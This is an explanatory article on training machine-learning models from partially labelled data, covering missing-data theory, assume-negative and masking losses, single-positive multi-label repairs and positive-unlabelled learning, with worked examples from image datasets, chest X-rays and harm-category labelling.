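# Learning from partially labelled or partially specified feedback in AI training

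## What can a missing label mean?

Most machine-learning systems are trained to match judgements of examples made by people or programs. In partially labelled data, some of those judgements are missing. For example, an annotator may tag the dog in a photograph without checking for a leash, or raters may score half of a chatbot's replies and skip the rest. A training procedure can count a missing label as "no", leave it out or fill it in, and how well each option works depends mostly on why the label is missing. Survey statisticians were already working on this problem in the 1950s.

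### Basic terms

A label is the recorded answer to a question about one example, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a reply is harmful. Many datasets have labels for several yes-or-no questions about each example, so one photograph can have an answer for "dog" and a blank for "leash". A training loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label, and training changes the model in small steps that lower the total loss. The usual loss for yes-or-no questions is binary cross-entropy. If the model gives "yes" a probability of f, the loss is −log f when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − f) when it is "no". A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the label is "yes" and about 2.3 if it is "no".

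In reinforcement learning, a system acts or writes a response, then receives a reward, which is a number for how good the outcome was. It is not given an answer to copy. The model being trained is called the policy when it is treated as a rule for choosing actions or responses. People cannot score every response that a language model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on human or AI judgements and use its scores instead. Where a task allows an automatic check, a verifier (such as unit tests for a program or an answer key for a maths problem) accepts or rejects each response.

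### Four kinds of gap

In the simplest case, a label is missing because nobody checked that category. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a photograph collection with 19,794 possible categories, too many for a person to check for each picture. An image classifier proposes some categories, people confirm or reject them, and every other category counts as unknown.

Other data contain only positive labels, with no confirmed negatives. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs where many pictures show an insect on a plant but the label names only one of the two. Wildlife records similarly list places where somebody saw a species but not places where it is absent. Learning a yes-or-no classifier from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning.

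A label can also be present but vague. For example, a newspaper caption might name three people, one of whom is the person in the photograph. *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (Wu, Lv and Sugiyama, 2021) defines a partial label as a set of candidates that always includes the true one, and mentions face recognition and birdsong classification as applications. The label "not a sparrow" is an extreme case, since its candidate set contains every other bird. A blank label leaves every possibility in the set. Statisticians call all of these coarse data, which *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) describes as observing a subset of the possible values.

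In reinforcement learning, a missing label can be a reward that the learner never sees. For example, a household robot might get a score for its cleaning only when its owner is home. Breaking a vase is just as bad when the owner is out, but the robot gets no score for it.

"Partially labelled" may refer to any of three kinds of data. *The Emerging Trends of Multi-Label Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes data with missing labels from "semi-supervised" data, where a few examples have all their labels and the rest have none, and from "partial" multi-label data, where each example has too many labels and some are wrong.

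### What to do with a blank

Suppose a classifier gives a response a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and the label is blank. With binary cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is the prediction minus the target, so the ways of treating the blank are easy to compare.

The assume-negative rule counts the blank as "no", which sets the target to 0 and pushes the score down with a force of 0.9. Counting it as "yes" sets the target to 1 and pushes the score up with a force of 0.1. Masking deletes the blank's term from the loss, so the blank does not push the score. *LVIS* (2019), a dataset for finding objects in images, applies the same idea to evaluation. If a model predicts a category in an image where nobody checked for it, *LVIS* leaves that prediction out.

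Masking works only if the recorded labels include both "yes" and "no". Cole and colleagues point out that if every recorded label is a "yes", a model can minimise the masked loss by answering "yes" to everything.

A pseudo-label is a model's guess at a missing label, used as a training target. If a model predicts 0.9 and is then trained on that same 0.9 as the target, the guess doesn't change the model. A guess has an effect only if it is rounded to a firm "yes" or comes from a different or earlier model. The danger is that a mistaken guess becomes the next model's training data, which *Classification of Chest XRay Diseases through image processing and analysis techniques* (2026) calls error propagation.

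The remaining option is to model why the label is missing. This usually means estimating each case's probability of being labelled, called the labelling propensity, and giving extra weight to labelled cases with a low propensity.

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared most of these options on 224,316 chest X-rays. A program read the radiologists' written reports and marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative, uncertain (where the report hedged) or blank (where it didn't mention the finding). The researchers then trained the same network in five ways that differed only in how they handled "uncertain", and tested the results on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled by hand. The scores below are AUC values, which give the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Pure guessing would score 0.5.

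| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation (filled air spaces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Counted as "no" | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Counted as "yes" | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Model's own guess | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| A class of its own | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No single way of handling uncertain labels was best for every finding. Counting them as "yes" beat counting them as "no" on atelectasis (p = 0.03), and giving them a separate class beat masking them on cardiomegaly (p < 0.01). The differences on consolidation and the two other findings that the researchers compared could be due to chance. Irvin and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how radiologists write. "Possible atelectasis" tends to mean that atelectasis is the likeliest reading. Radiologists also commonly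 write that a shadow could be either atelectasis or consolidation, and the panel of radiologists often judged such cases to be atelectasis. An "uncertain" label therefore leans towards "yes" for one finding and towards "no" for another.

An "uncertain" mark carries some information, and a true blank may carry less, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about blanks. *CheXpert* doesn't seem to make the same comparison for real blanks. Its label counts place every training study under positive, uncertain or negative, so a fracture that the report never mentioned was evidently treated as negative.

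### How much can the data settle?

For example, a developer collects 1,000 chatbot responses, and raters label 600 of them, 300 as harmful. What share of the 1,000 is harmful?

Write q for the harmful share among the 400 blanks. Then

harm rate = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × q = 0.3 + 0.4q

The labels fix the 0.6 and the 0.5 but not q, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the harm rate can be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Counting blanks as "no" sets q to 0 and gives 30%, while counting them as "yes" sets q to 1 and gives 70%. Dropping them gives 300 out of 600, or 50%, which is the formula's answer for q = 0.5. Even dropping them involves an assumption if the 50% is used as an estimate for all 1,000 responses, because the blanks must then be harmful at the same rate as the labelled cases.

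The economist Charles Manski worked out ranges of this kind for missing outcomes in 1989. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general rule that, with no assumptions about the missing outcomes, the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which here is 40 points. Increasing the number of labels from 600 to 600,000 would reduce the sampling error on the 50% figure from about 4 points either way to close to 0.1, but if raters still skipped four responses in ten, the range would still run from 30% to 70%.

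A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The harm rate is not identifiable, and the usual term for it is "partially identified", which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines as compatible with several values given the distribution of the observed data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that identification is a matter of degree, so ruling out everything below 30% and above 70% is still useful.

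The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because the ranges were too wide to be useful. That seems too hasty, since a wide range can still be enough for some decisions. If the developer's rule is to withdraw any chatbot with a harm rate above 20%, the 600 labels are already enough to decide. They are not enough if the threshold is 50%, and a report of "50%, plus or minus 4" would then badly mislead whoever has to decide.

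### Three reasons for a blank

With the 1,000 responses fixed, only an assumption about q can narrow the range, and a reasonable assumption requires knowing how the labels came to be missing. Donald Rubin's 1976 paper introduced the standard classification of missing data. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) restate his three cases in terms of what causes the data to be missing.

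Labels are missing completely at random if the chance that a label is missing does not depend on anything about the case. For example, a server crash might wipe 40% of the ratings regardless of content. The labelled responses are then a fair sample, q is about 0.5, and 50% is a sound estimate.

Labels are missing at random if the chance of a gap may depend on what the developer can observe but, once that is taken as given, has no further connection with the label itself. In symbols, with x for the observed features and y for the true label, P(gap | x, y) = P(gap | x). The name is a poor one, because the gaps can follow a very strong pattern. Suppose half of the 1,000 responses are about coding and half about medicine, and raters find the coding ones tedious:

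| Topic | Responses | Labelled | Marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 200 | 20 |
| Medicine | 500 | 400 | 280 |

The totals are the same as before. But if the gaps are random within each topic, 10% of all coding responses and 70% of all medical responses are harmful. That makes 50 + 350 = 400 harmful responses, a rate of 40%. Weighting by propensity gives the same answer. A coding response had a 0.4 chance of being labelled, so each labelled one counts 2.5 times. A medical response had a 0.8 chance, so each labelled one counts 1.25 times. With 20 coding and 280 medical responses labelled harmful, the weighted total is 20 × 2.5 + 280 × 1.25 = 400.

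This is also the case in which masking is safest for training. Among responses with the same features, the labelled and blank ones are harmful at the same rate, so a classifier trained only on the labelled ones can learn the right probability for each response, even though the raw average of the labels is 10 points off. But it needs some labels for every kind of response, and Open Images shows how this can fail. In its validation and test photographs, people check the categories that an image classifier scores above 0.5. The score depends only on the image, so labels are missing at random given the image. But a category that never scores above 0.5 is never checked this way, and weighting the other labels cannot make up for having none in that category.

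Labels are missing not at random if whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything observed. Mohan and Pearl's example is a school survey in which obese pupils are too embarrassed to give their weight. Raters who close the window when a reply disturbs them produce the same pattern. If 300 of the 400 blanks arose this way, q is 0.75 and the true harm rate is 60%. Neither dropping the blanks nor weighting them by topic would reveal that rate.

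No analysis of the 1,000 responses alone can tell these cases apart, because the same 600 labels and 400 blanks fit every value of q. Mohan and Pearl show that data can contradict some assumptions about gaps, typically when several variables have them. They also complain of a tendency to "blindly assume" that data are missing at random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that authors define the term differently. Some require the condition only for the pattern of gaps that occurred, while others require it for every pattern that could have occurred, often with the same citation to Rubin.

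### Narrowing the range

An assumption can bound q without fixing its value. For example, a developer who believes that raters mostly skip replies that look harmless can assume that the blanks are no worse than the labelled cases. Then q is at most 0.5, and the range shrinks to between 30% and 50%.

Manski describes another middle course with three clinicians whose separate records put patient survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true survival rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%. The same reasoning applies to rating teams. Suppose a second team gets a random sample of the same chatbot's responses, labels 70 in every 100 and marks 20 of those harmful, which gives a range of 20% to 50%. If both teams apply the same standard, the harm rate lies between 30% and 50%. However, Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility"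 is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

Alternatively, the developer could collect better data by drawing 100 of the 400 blanks at random and paying for careful labels. If 25 turn out harmful, q is about 0.25, and the harm rate is about 40%, give or take 3 or 4 points. The random draw replaces the earlier assumption, provided that somebody labels all 100. If the new raters also skip the replies that upset the original raters, some of the original uncertainty returns.

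## What goes wrong when an unchecked category counts as absent?

Counting an unchecked category as absent is the most common choice when each example has many yes-or-no labels, and it is usually correct. The harm comes from the minority of unchecked categories that are actually present. For example, if an annotator tags the dog in a photograph but not its clearly visible leash, the leash is counted as absent.

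Let L be the number of categories and fᵢ the probability that the model gives to category i. The assume-negative loss for one image is

−(1/L) × [ sum of log fᵢ over categories marked "yes" + sum of log(1 − fᵢ) over all other categories ]

and the masked loss is

−(1/L) × [ sum of log fᵢ over categories marked "yes" + sum of log(1 − fᵢ) over categories marked "no" ]

The only difference is that the second sum includes the blanks in the first formula and leaves them out in the second.

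If the model gives the leash a probability of 0.7, the gradient for its score under assume-negative is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 (leaving aside the factor 1/L). Training moves a score against its gradient, so the score falls. With the correct label, the gradient would be 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the score would rise. The two gradients differ by exactly 1 whatever the model predicts. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to show that the extra downward push on an image's scores is proportional to its number of false negatives.

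If annotators mark one in ten visible leashes at random, the assume-negative loss is lowest when the model gives 0.1 to a photograph that plainly shows a leash, because the rare pushes up from marked leashes then balance the frequent pushes down from unmarked ones. Methods that correct for this using the class prior belong to positive-unlabelled learning. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It responded to much the same regions of each picture as a network trained on complete labels, but gave lower scores to categories that were present. Multiplying the positive regional scores by a constant after training recovered some of the lost accuracy.

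Masking avoids these pushes, but it fails when every recorded label is a "yes". Every gradient in the masked loss is then f − 1, which is negative, so training only raises scores and the model drifts towards predicting "yes" for everything.

### How much damage the wrong labels do

Treating unchecked categories as absent often works tolerably because most categories are absent from most images. The COCO dataset is fully labelled for 80 categories, and about 96% of those labels are "no" (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss*). An average image therefore contains about three of the categories. If an annotator marks only one of them, treating the other 79 as absent is wrong for about two and right for the remaining 97%.

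The problem is much worse for common categories. "Person" appears in 55% of COCO's training images, or about 45,200 of them. Ben-Baruch and colleagues consider a case where annotators mark only 1,000 of these. The remaining 44,200 would then become training examples of "no person" and make up more than half of the "no" labels for that category.

Cole and colleagues measured the overall drop in performance by taking four fully labelled datasets and keeping only one randomly chosen "yes" per training image. The datasets were PASCAL VOC (20 object categories), COCO, NUS-WIDE (81 categories of Flickr photographs) and CUB (bird photographs with 312 attributes such as colours). They scored the trained networks by mean average precision. For each category, the test images are ranked by the model's score, and average precision is higher when the true cases are nearer the top. The mean is taken over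 all categories, and a perfect score is 100.

On COCO, a network trained on complete labels scored 75.8, and one trained with assume-negative scored 64.1. A third network, given the same single "yes" per image plus every true "no" and no false ones, scored 70.5. So of the 11.7 points lost, 5.3 came from having fewer positives and 6.4 from the false negatives, even though only about 3% of the assumed labels were wrong. On CUB, where an average image has more than 30 true attributes, the missing positives accounted for 10.8 points of the loss and the false negatives for 2.2. No treatment of the assumed "no" labels can fully restore the missing positives.

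The COCO gap shrank to 7.7 points when the researchers froze the network's image features and trained only its last layer. They argue that wrong labels do more harm when they can also alter the features.

Even when each image had one "yes" and one confirmed "no", the masked loss scored below assume-negative in seven of eight comparisons.

Mean average precision may understate the harm for some users. If all the scores in a category shrink in proportion, their ranking stays the same, so the fall from 0.7 to 0.1 does not by itself change the metric. But a moderation system that acts only on scores above 0.5 would miss the case.

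### Softening the assumed "no"

Later methods still build on the fixes proposed in 2021 and 2022. Cole and colleagues tried four. The simplest multiplies the loss term for each unchecked category by 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of categories, so that all the unchecked categories together weigh as much as the one "yes". With 80 categories, the gradient for "leash" drops from +0.7 to about +0.009.

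Label smoothing moves the targets from 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95. This hardly changes the leash's gradient, which is still +0.65, but it stops training from pushing any unchecked category's score below 0.05.

A third repair leaves the blanks out of the loss and adds a penalty to stop the classifier from saying yes to everything. The penalty grows as the average number of predicted positives per image moves away from an expected number, k. The fourth, regularised online label estimation (ROLE), also keeps an adjustable guess for every blank. The classifier and the guesses are trained to match each other, and both have to fit the known positives and k. In the experiments, k came from the complete labels, which someone with only one label per image would not have.

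Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels*, instead reward the model for being unsure about blanks. Their loss for a blank is −αH(f), where H(f) = −[f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f)] is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at f = 0.5, and α sets the strength. The gradient works out as

α × f(1 − f) × log( f / (1 − f) )

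For the leash, scored at 0.7, the gradient is 0.18α, or about 0.04 at α = 0.2, the best setting on VOC. It is zero at 0.5 and approaches zero again near 0 and 1. The marked positives therefore dominate early in training, when most predictions are close to 0.5. Later, a blank whose score has risen close to 1 mostly stays there, whereas assume-negative pushes those scores down hardest. The opposite policy, rewarding confident predictions on blanks, did terribly, scoring 32.5 on COCO.

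The researchers then added pseudo-labels, but only for "no". After a few rounds of training, they gradually turned the lowest-scoring blanks in each category into soft "no" labels, up to 90% of them. On COCO, 99.7% of these labels were right. A blank picked at random would be a true "no" about 97% of the time, so picking the lowest-scoring ones cut the error rate from about 3% to 0.3%. The pseudo-labels added 0.2 points on COCO and 1.0 on CUB, but the gain on CUB disappeared when the researchers guessed "yes" labels too.

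### True labels first, false ones later

Another group of repairs keeps the assume-negative rule and tries to catch its mistakes during training, using the order in which networks fit their labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification*, trained a network on COCO with one "yes" per image and every blank counted as "no". The loss peaked in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) for 82.6% of the true "no" labels, and later for 82.7% of the false ones. If a leash is wrongly marked "no", for example, the network first learns what a leash looks like, which raises the loss on that label, and only afterwards fits the wrong label.

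A late peak is not enough to identify a false label, because true "no" labels are so numerous. About 13 per image (17.4% of them) have late peaks, compared with roughly 2 false ones. Kim and colleagues use the size of the loss instead. When the model scores the leash at 0.7, its "no" has a loss of 1.2, while the "no" for a category scored at 0.02 has a loss of 0.02. In each epoch after the first, their method selects the blanks with the largest losses, and on COCO the share it selects grows by 0.2 percentage points per epoch. It then either rejects them, which makes the leash's gradient 0, or corrects them to "yes", which makes the gradient −0.3, the same as for a true label.

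The correction can last one epoch or be permanent. Permanent corrections were right more often but did not reliably improve scores, perhaps because each mistake stays in the data for the rest of training. In one photograph of a truck, the method added "car" and "person", neither of which was there. A faster schedule did worse because it changed too many correct "no" labels to "yes".

The table compares the repairs when the whole network is trained. Small differences between papers mean little, because the training runs were separate. In Zhou and colleagues' own runs, for example, plain assume-negative scored 64.9 on COCO.

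| Treatment of blanks | Source | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None blank (complete labels) | Cole and colleagues | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| Assume-negative | Cole and colleagues | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| Down-weighted "no" | Cole and colleagues | 86.5 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 20.3 |
| Label smoothing | Cole and colleagues | 86.7 | 66.9 | 44.9 | 17.9 |
| Masked, with expected number of positives | Cole and colleagues | 85.5 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
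| ROLE | Cole and colleagues | 87.9 | 66.3 | 43.1 | 15.0 |
| Entropy loss with "no" guesses | Zhou and colleagues | 89.2 | 70.9 | 47.6 | 21.8 |
| Large losses rejected | Kim and colleagues | 89.2 | 71.0 | 47.4 | 19.5 |
| Large losses corrected for one epoch | Kim and colleagues | 89.0 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 20.4 |

On VOC, the best repairs nearly close the gap to training with complete labels. On COCO, they close more than half of it and score close to the 70.5 of the network trained with one "yes" per image and no false negatives. On CUB, they remain far behind complete labels. ROLE did better when the image features stayed frozen for the first few epochs, reaching 69.0 on COCO and 51.0 on NUS-WIDE.

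Kim and colleagues found that one label on every COCO image gave better classifiers than all 80 labels on a tenth of the images, even though the latter uses eight times as many labels. With temporary correction, one label per image did about as well as complete labels on 30% of the images. These results are encouraging for anyone with a fixed labelling budget.

Any images with complete labels can also be used to check the guesses. In *Dual-Decoupling Learning and Metric-Adaptive Thresholding for Semi-Supervised Multi-Label Learning*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) choose each category's cut-off for a pseudo-"yes" by testing which value works best on those images.

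### Datasets that record "not checked"

The experiments above created blanks by deleting labels at random. Open Images and LVIS have real blanks, and both distinguish "absent" from "not checked". In the sixth version of Open Images, 9 million training images have about seven recorded labels each, out of 9,600 categories, which leaves more than 86 billion blanks. Marking unchecked categories with a third value takes almost no extra effort and lets users of the data decide how to treat them. If the publishers had stored every blank as 0, nobody could now tell a confirmed absence from an unchecked category.

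Researchers who tried both treatments on these datasets got conflicting results:

| Dataset | Source | Masked | Assume-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images, version 3 | Kim and colleagues | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Open Images, version 6 | Ben-Baruch and colleagues | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| *LVIS* | Ben-Baruch and colleagues | 74.5 | 77.8 |

Despite the tie on version 6, masking leads by 93.2 to 91.1 when common categories count for more in the average. The two Open Images experiments used different networks as well as different versions of the data, so it's hard to say why assume-negative did so much better in one of them. The version 3 results also show that findings from simulated blanks may not carry over to real ones. Label smoothing and down-weighting had both beaten plain assume-negative on COCO, where the blanks were simulated, but on version 3 they scored 75.0 and 77.0, well below its 82.0.

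Ben-Baruch and colleagues think the right treatment depends on the category. In *LVIS*, counting unchecked categories as absent worked better on average but worse for "person", where it scored 97.2 against 99.8. Annotators had marked "person" in only 1,928 images, although *LVIS* uses the same photographs as COCO, where more than half contain people. The number of marks is therefore no guide to how common a category is. In Open Images, annotators had marked "black" in only 1,688 of 9 million images, but "boat" and "snow" in more than 100,000 each.

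Their selective loss estimates the frequencies first. A temporary model, trained with masking, predicts every category in every image, and the average prediction for a category serves as its estimated prior. (In a test on COCO with 1,000 labels kept per category, the estimated ranking of categories had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one.) The final model then masks a blank in either of two cases:

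- The category's estimated prior is above a threshold, which was 5% for Open Images.
- The model currently ranks the category among the likeliest blanks for that image. For Open Images this meant the top 200.

Every other blank counts as "no". The leash would probably fall under the second rule, because 0.7 is a high score for a blank. A colour such as "black" would fall under the first rule.

The selective loss scored 86.7 on version 6 of Open Images and 78.6 on *LVIS*, where the score for "person" returned to 99.8. Part of the gain came from a separate change that gives confirmed "no" labels more weight than assumed ones. On Open Images, this change alone reached 86.3 with every blank counted as "no", so the selection added only about 0.4 points.

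The same researchers showed that the better treatment depends on how the labels were removed. When they deleted each COCO label with the same probability, masking always worked better. When they instead kept a fixed number of "yes" and "no" labels per category, assume-negative worked better. This is probably because random deletion removes the same share of every category's positives while leaving plenty of confirmed "no" labels to learn from. Keeping a fixed number leaves few confirmed "no" labels, but it removes few or none of the positives in a rare category, and most categories are rare.

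### Missing labels for harmful content

A prompt can fall into several harm categories at once, just as a photograph can show several objects. A user who asks how to hurt a hated neighbour without getting caught is expressing hatred, threatening physical harm and planning a deception. For *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built three datasets of prompts and chatbot replies with 15 harm categories. To save money, they gave each of the 88,762 training examples only its most salient label and treated the other 14 as unobserved. Ten annotators labelled each of the 15,063 validation and test examples in full, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

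The full labels contain 24,034 positives, about 1.6 per example. If the training examples are similar, giving each one only one label leaves out more than a third of the harm categories present.

Missing labels in test data can also make correct answers count as errors. If a prompt about an illegal child-abuse ring is labelled only "illegal activity", a detector that also reports child exploitation is marked as giving a false positive. A developer who trusted that score might choose the worse detector. Kou and colleagues report that SLDRO, an earlier detector, looked good on single-label tests but reached a mean average precision of only 44.5 on the full labels, compared with 50.3 for their own detector.

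Their detector assigns pseudo-labels to the unchecked categories, and they offer a proof that this beats assume-negative. The proof assumes that the pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as marking every unchecked category absent, which is the point in doubt. It also compares upper bounds on how much data each method needs, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a lower error. The experiment is better evidence, but the method uses the fully labelled validation set to decide how many pseudo-positives each category should get, so a developer would need such a set too.

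### Blanks that are not random

Assume-negative was still the usual baseline in 2025. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025), on satellite and aerial images, calls it the common strategy and warns that models trained this way easily overfit the wrong labels. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) applies the single-label methods to situation recognition, the task of identifying what is happening in a picture. *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) describes pseudo-labelling as the dominant repair. Some newer versions get their guessed labels from CLIP, a model trained separately to match images with text, so it at least has not learned from the same false negatives.

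The more serious doubt is about how researchers simulate missing labels. Cole and colleagues kept one random "yes" for each image and acknowledged that real annotators may overlook small objects or prefer familiar categories. In *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the annotator names only the most prominent object. On COCO, they found that the network's features for handbags differed visibly depending on whether the handbag was the most prominent object. Across categories, features generally differed more between prominent and overlooked examples than between random groups of the same size.

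This probably weakens several of the repairs. If annotators mark only large handbags, the network may never learn to give a small one a high score. The wrong "no" label on a small handbag then produces a low loss, so it would be missed both by a method that searches for large losses and by one that masks the blanks most likely to be present.

Jin and colleagues try to find these hidden cases by adding a second source of examples. For each image, they take the unmarked category that the previous epoch's model ranks as most likely and keep it if CLIP also scores the image as a match. They average the features of the kept examples to form a second reference for each category, alongside the one built from marked examples. When an image is closer to the second reference than to the first, they raise the training target for that unmarked category. They report gains over earlier methods, but a handbag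 still has to be noticeable enough for the model to rank it highest among the unmarked categories.

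## How can a model learn from positive and unlabelled examples alone?

Suppose a developer has some chatbot replies that users reported as harmful and a large pool of replies that nobody has checked. Masking the unchecked replies fails because it leaves only harmful examples to train on, and assume-negative would mislabel every harmful reply in the pool. Positive-unlabelled learning also uses the class prior, which here is the share of all replies that are harmful. This lets the developer estimate how well a classifier does on harmless replies without having identified any. The same method applies to reward models trained on approved responses and to robots trained on examples of success.

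### Subtracting the hidden positives

Write π for the class prior. A classifier's risk is its average loss over the whole population:

risk = π × (loss of calling positives "yes") + (1 − π) × (loss of calling negatives "no")

The reported replies supply the first term, but no data supply the second directly. However, the pool is a mixture of positives and negatives in known proportions. If the developer scores every reply in the pool as though its label were "no", the average loss is

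pool loss = π × (loss of calling positives "no") + (1 − π) × (loss of calling negatives "no")

The last term is the missing one, so

negatives' share of the risk = pool loss − π × (loss of calling positives "no")

The developer can measure every term on the right-hand side. Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama developed this estimator in 2014 and 2015. It is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples equals the true risk.

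For example, suppose the prior is 0.3, the pool loss is 0.50, and the model gives the known positives (the reported replies) a 0.7 probability of being harmful. Calling those replies "no" then gives a loss of 1.2, and calling them "yes" gives a loss of 0.36. The negatives contribute 0.50 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.14 to the risk, which is a loss of 0.20 per harmless reply. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.14, or about 0.25.

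### When the estimate falls below zero

This estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true loss. Suppose a flexible model keeps training until the pool loss is 0.20, while the loss of calling known positives "no" stays at 1.2. The estimate is then 0.20 − 0.3 × 1.2 = −0.16. Three in ten replies in the pool are harmful, so if the model scored them like the reported ones, they alone would add 0.36 to the pool loss, which is more than its total of 0.20. The model must have memorised which replies came from the reported set and given low scores to similar ones in the pool.

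With binary cross-entropy, the estimator doesn't discourage this. The gradients for "yes" and "no" always differ by 1, so subtracting the "no" loss from the "yes" loss leaves a constant gradient that raises each known positive's score equally, however confident the model already is.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replace the negatives' share with zero whenever it would be negative:

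risk estimate = π × (loss of calling positives "yes") + max(0, pool loss − π × loss of calling positives "no")

In the example, −0.16 becomes 0, so lowering the pool loss further has no benefit. The training algorithm also checks the estimate on each small batch of data and, if it is below zero (or below a chosen tolerance), changes the model to raise it. The corrected estimator is biased upwards, but for a fixed classifier with some loss on negatives, the bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

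In one experiment, a network learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. A comparison network learned from 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labelled. With the unbiased estimator, the first network's test loss started lower than the comparison network's but ended higher, while its estimated training loss fell below zero. With the correction, it finished with the lowest test loss of the three. A simple linear model gave identical results with and without the correction, so the problem comes from the model's flexibility.

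### Dividing by the labelling rate

An older method keeps the assume-negative rule and corrects the classifier's output afterwards. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published it in 2008. In their set-up, each positive has the same chance c of receiving a label, and negatives never receive one. For a reply with features x,

P(labelled | x) = c × P(positive | x)

An ordinary classifier can learn the left side, the probability that a reply is labelled. Suppose users report a random quarter of harmful replies. If the classifier gives a reply a 0.2 chance of having been reported, the reply's chance of being harmful is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. A reply is therefore more likely harmful than not when the classifier's output is above 0.125, rather than 0.5. Dividing by 0.1 likewise corrects the model in the earlier example, which learned to predict 0.1 for visible leashes because annotators marked only one in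 ten.

A developer can use the same reasoning to give each unlabelled reply a split label. Among 100 replies that each have a 0.8 chance of being harmful, 80 are harmful and users report 20 of those. That leaves 60 harmful and 20 harmless replies without a label, so the developer can train on each one as 0.75 of a positive and 0.25 of a negative.

The developer still needs to know c. A simple estimate is the classifier's average output on reported replies that it hasn't trained on, but this works only if every harmful reply can be identified with certainty from its features. Kiryo and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. If the features of harmful replies indicate, on average, only a 0.8 chance of harm, the estimate of c is 0.2 instead of 0.25, and the reply above is wrongly given a probability of 1 instead of 0.8.

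### Which positives get a label

So far we have assumed that the known positives are a fair sample of all positives. (Even then, the missing labels are not "missing at random" in Rubin's sense, because negatives are never labelled.) The replies that users report are probably not such a sample. In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) call random labelling a strong and usually unrealistic assumption. They contrast it with labelling in which a positive's features affect its chance of being labelled, including the case where positives that resemble negatives are less likely to get a label.

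Suppose half of all harmful replies are blatant and half are subtle, and users report 40% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The overall reporting rate is still one in four, but 80% of the reported replies are blatant. If the loss is 2.0 for calling a blatant reply "no" and 0.4 for calling a subtle one "no", the average loss over all harmful replies is 1.2, as before, but the average over the reported ones is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.68. The estimate for the negatives is then 0.50 − 0.3 × 1.68, or about zero, while the true figure is 0.14.

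Zavitsanos and Paliouras give a general formula. With e(x) for the propensity of a positive with features x and c for the average propensity, the bias in the estimated risk is

π × Cov( e(x)/c, "yes" loss − "no" loss )

where the covariance is taken over positives. It disappears when the propensity is constant. Changing the loss function may change the size of the bias, but it doesn't address the cause.

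Weighting by propensity addresses this. Each reported blatant reply counts 2.5 times and each subtle one 10 times, which brings the average back to 1.2. But the propensities can't be inferred from the data alone. A 20% chance of a report could mean that 80% of such replies are harmful and users report a quarter of those, or that 20% are harmful and users report them all. Methods that estimate the propensity along with the classifier, such as SAREM and LBE, need further assumptions to tell these cases apart.

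### What a wrong prior does

The class prior matters just as much. In the worked example, the pool loss and the loss on known positives stay the same, but the estimate depends heavily on what the developer assumes:

| Assumed class prior | Estimated share of the risk from negatives |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 (true value) | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 |

An error of 0.1 in the prior moves the estimate by 0.12, which is almost as large as the quantity being estimated. The non-negative correction would set the last value to zero and hide the clue that the prior is too high.

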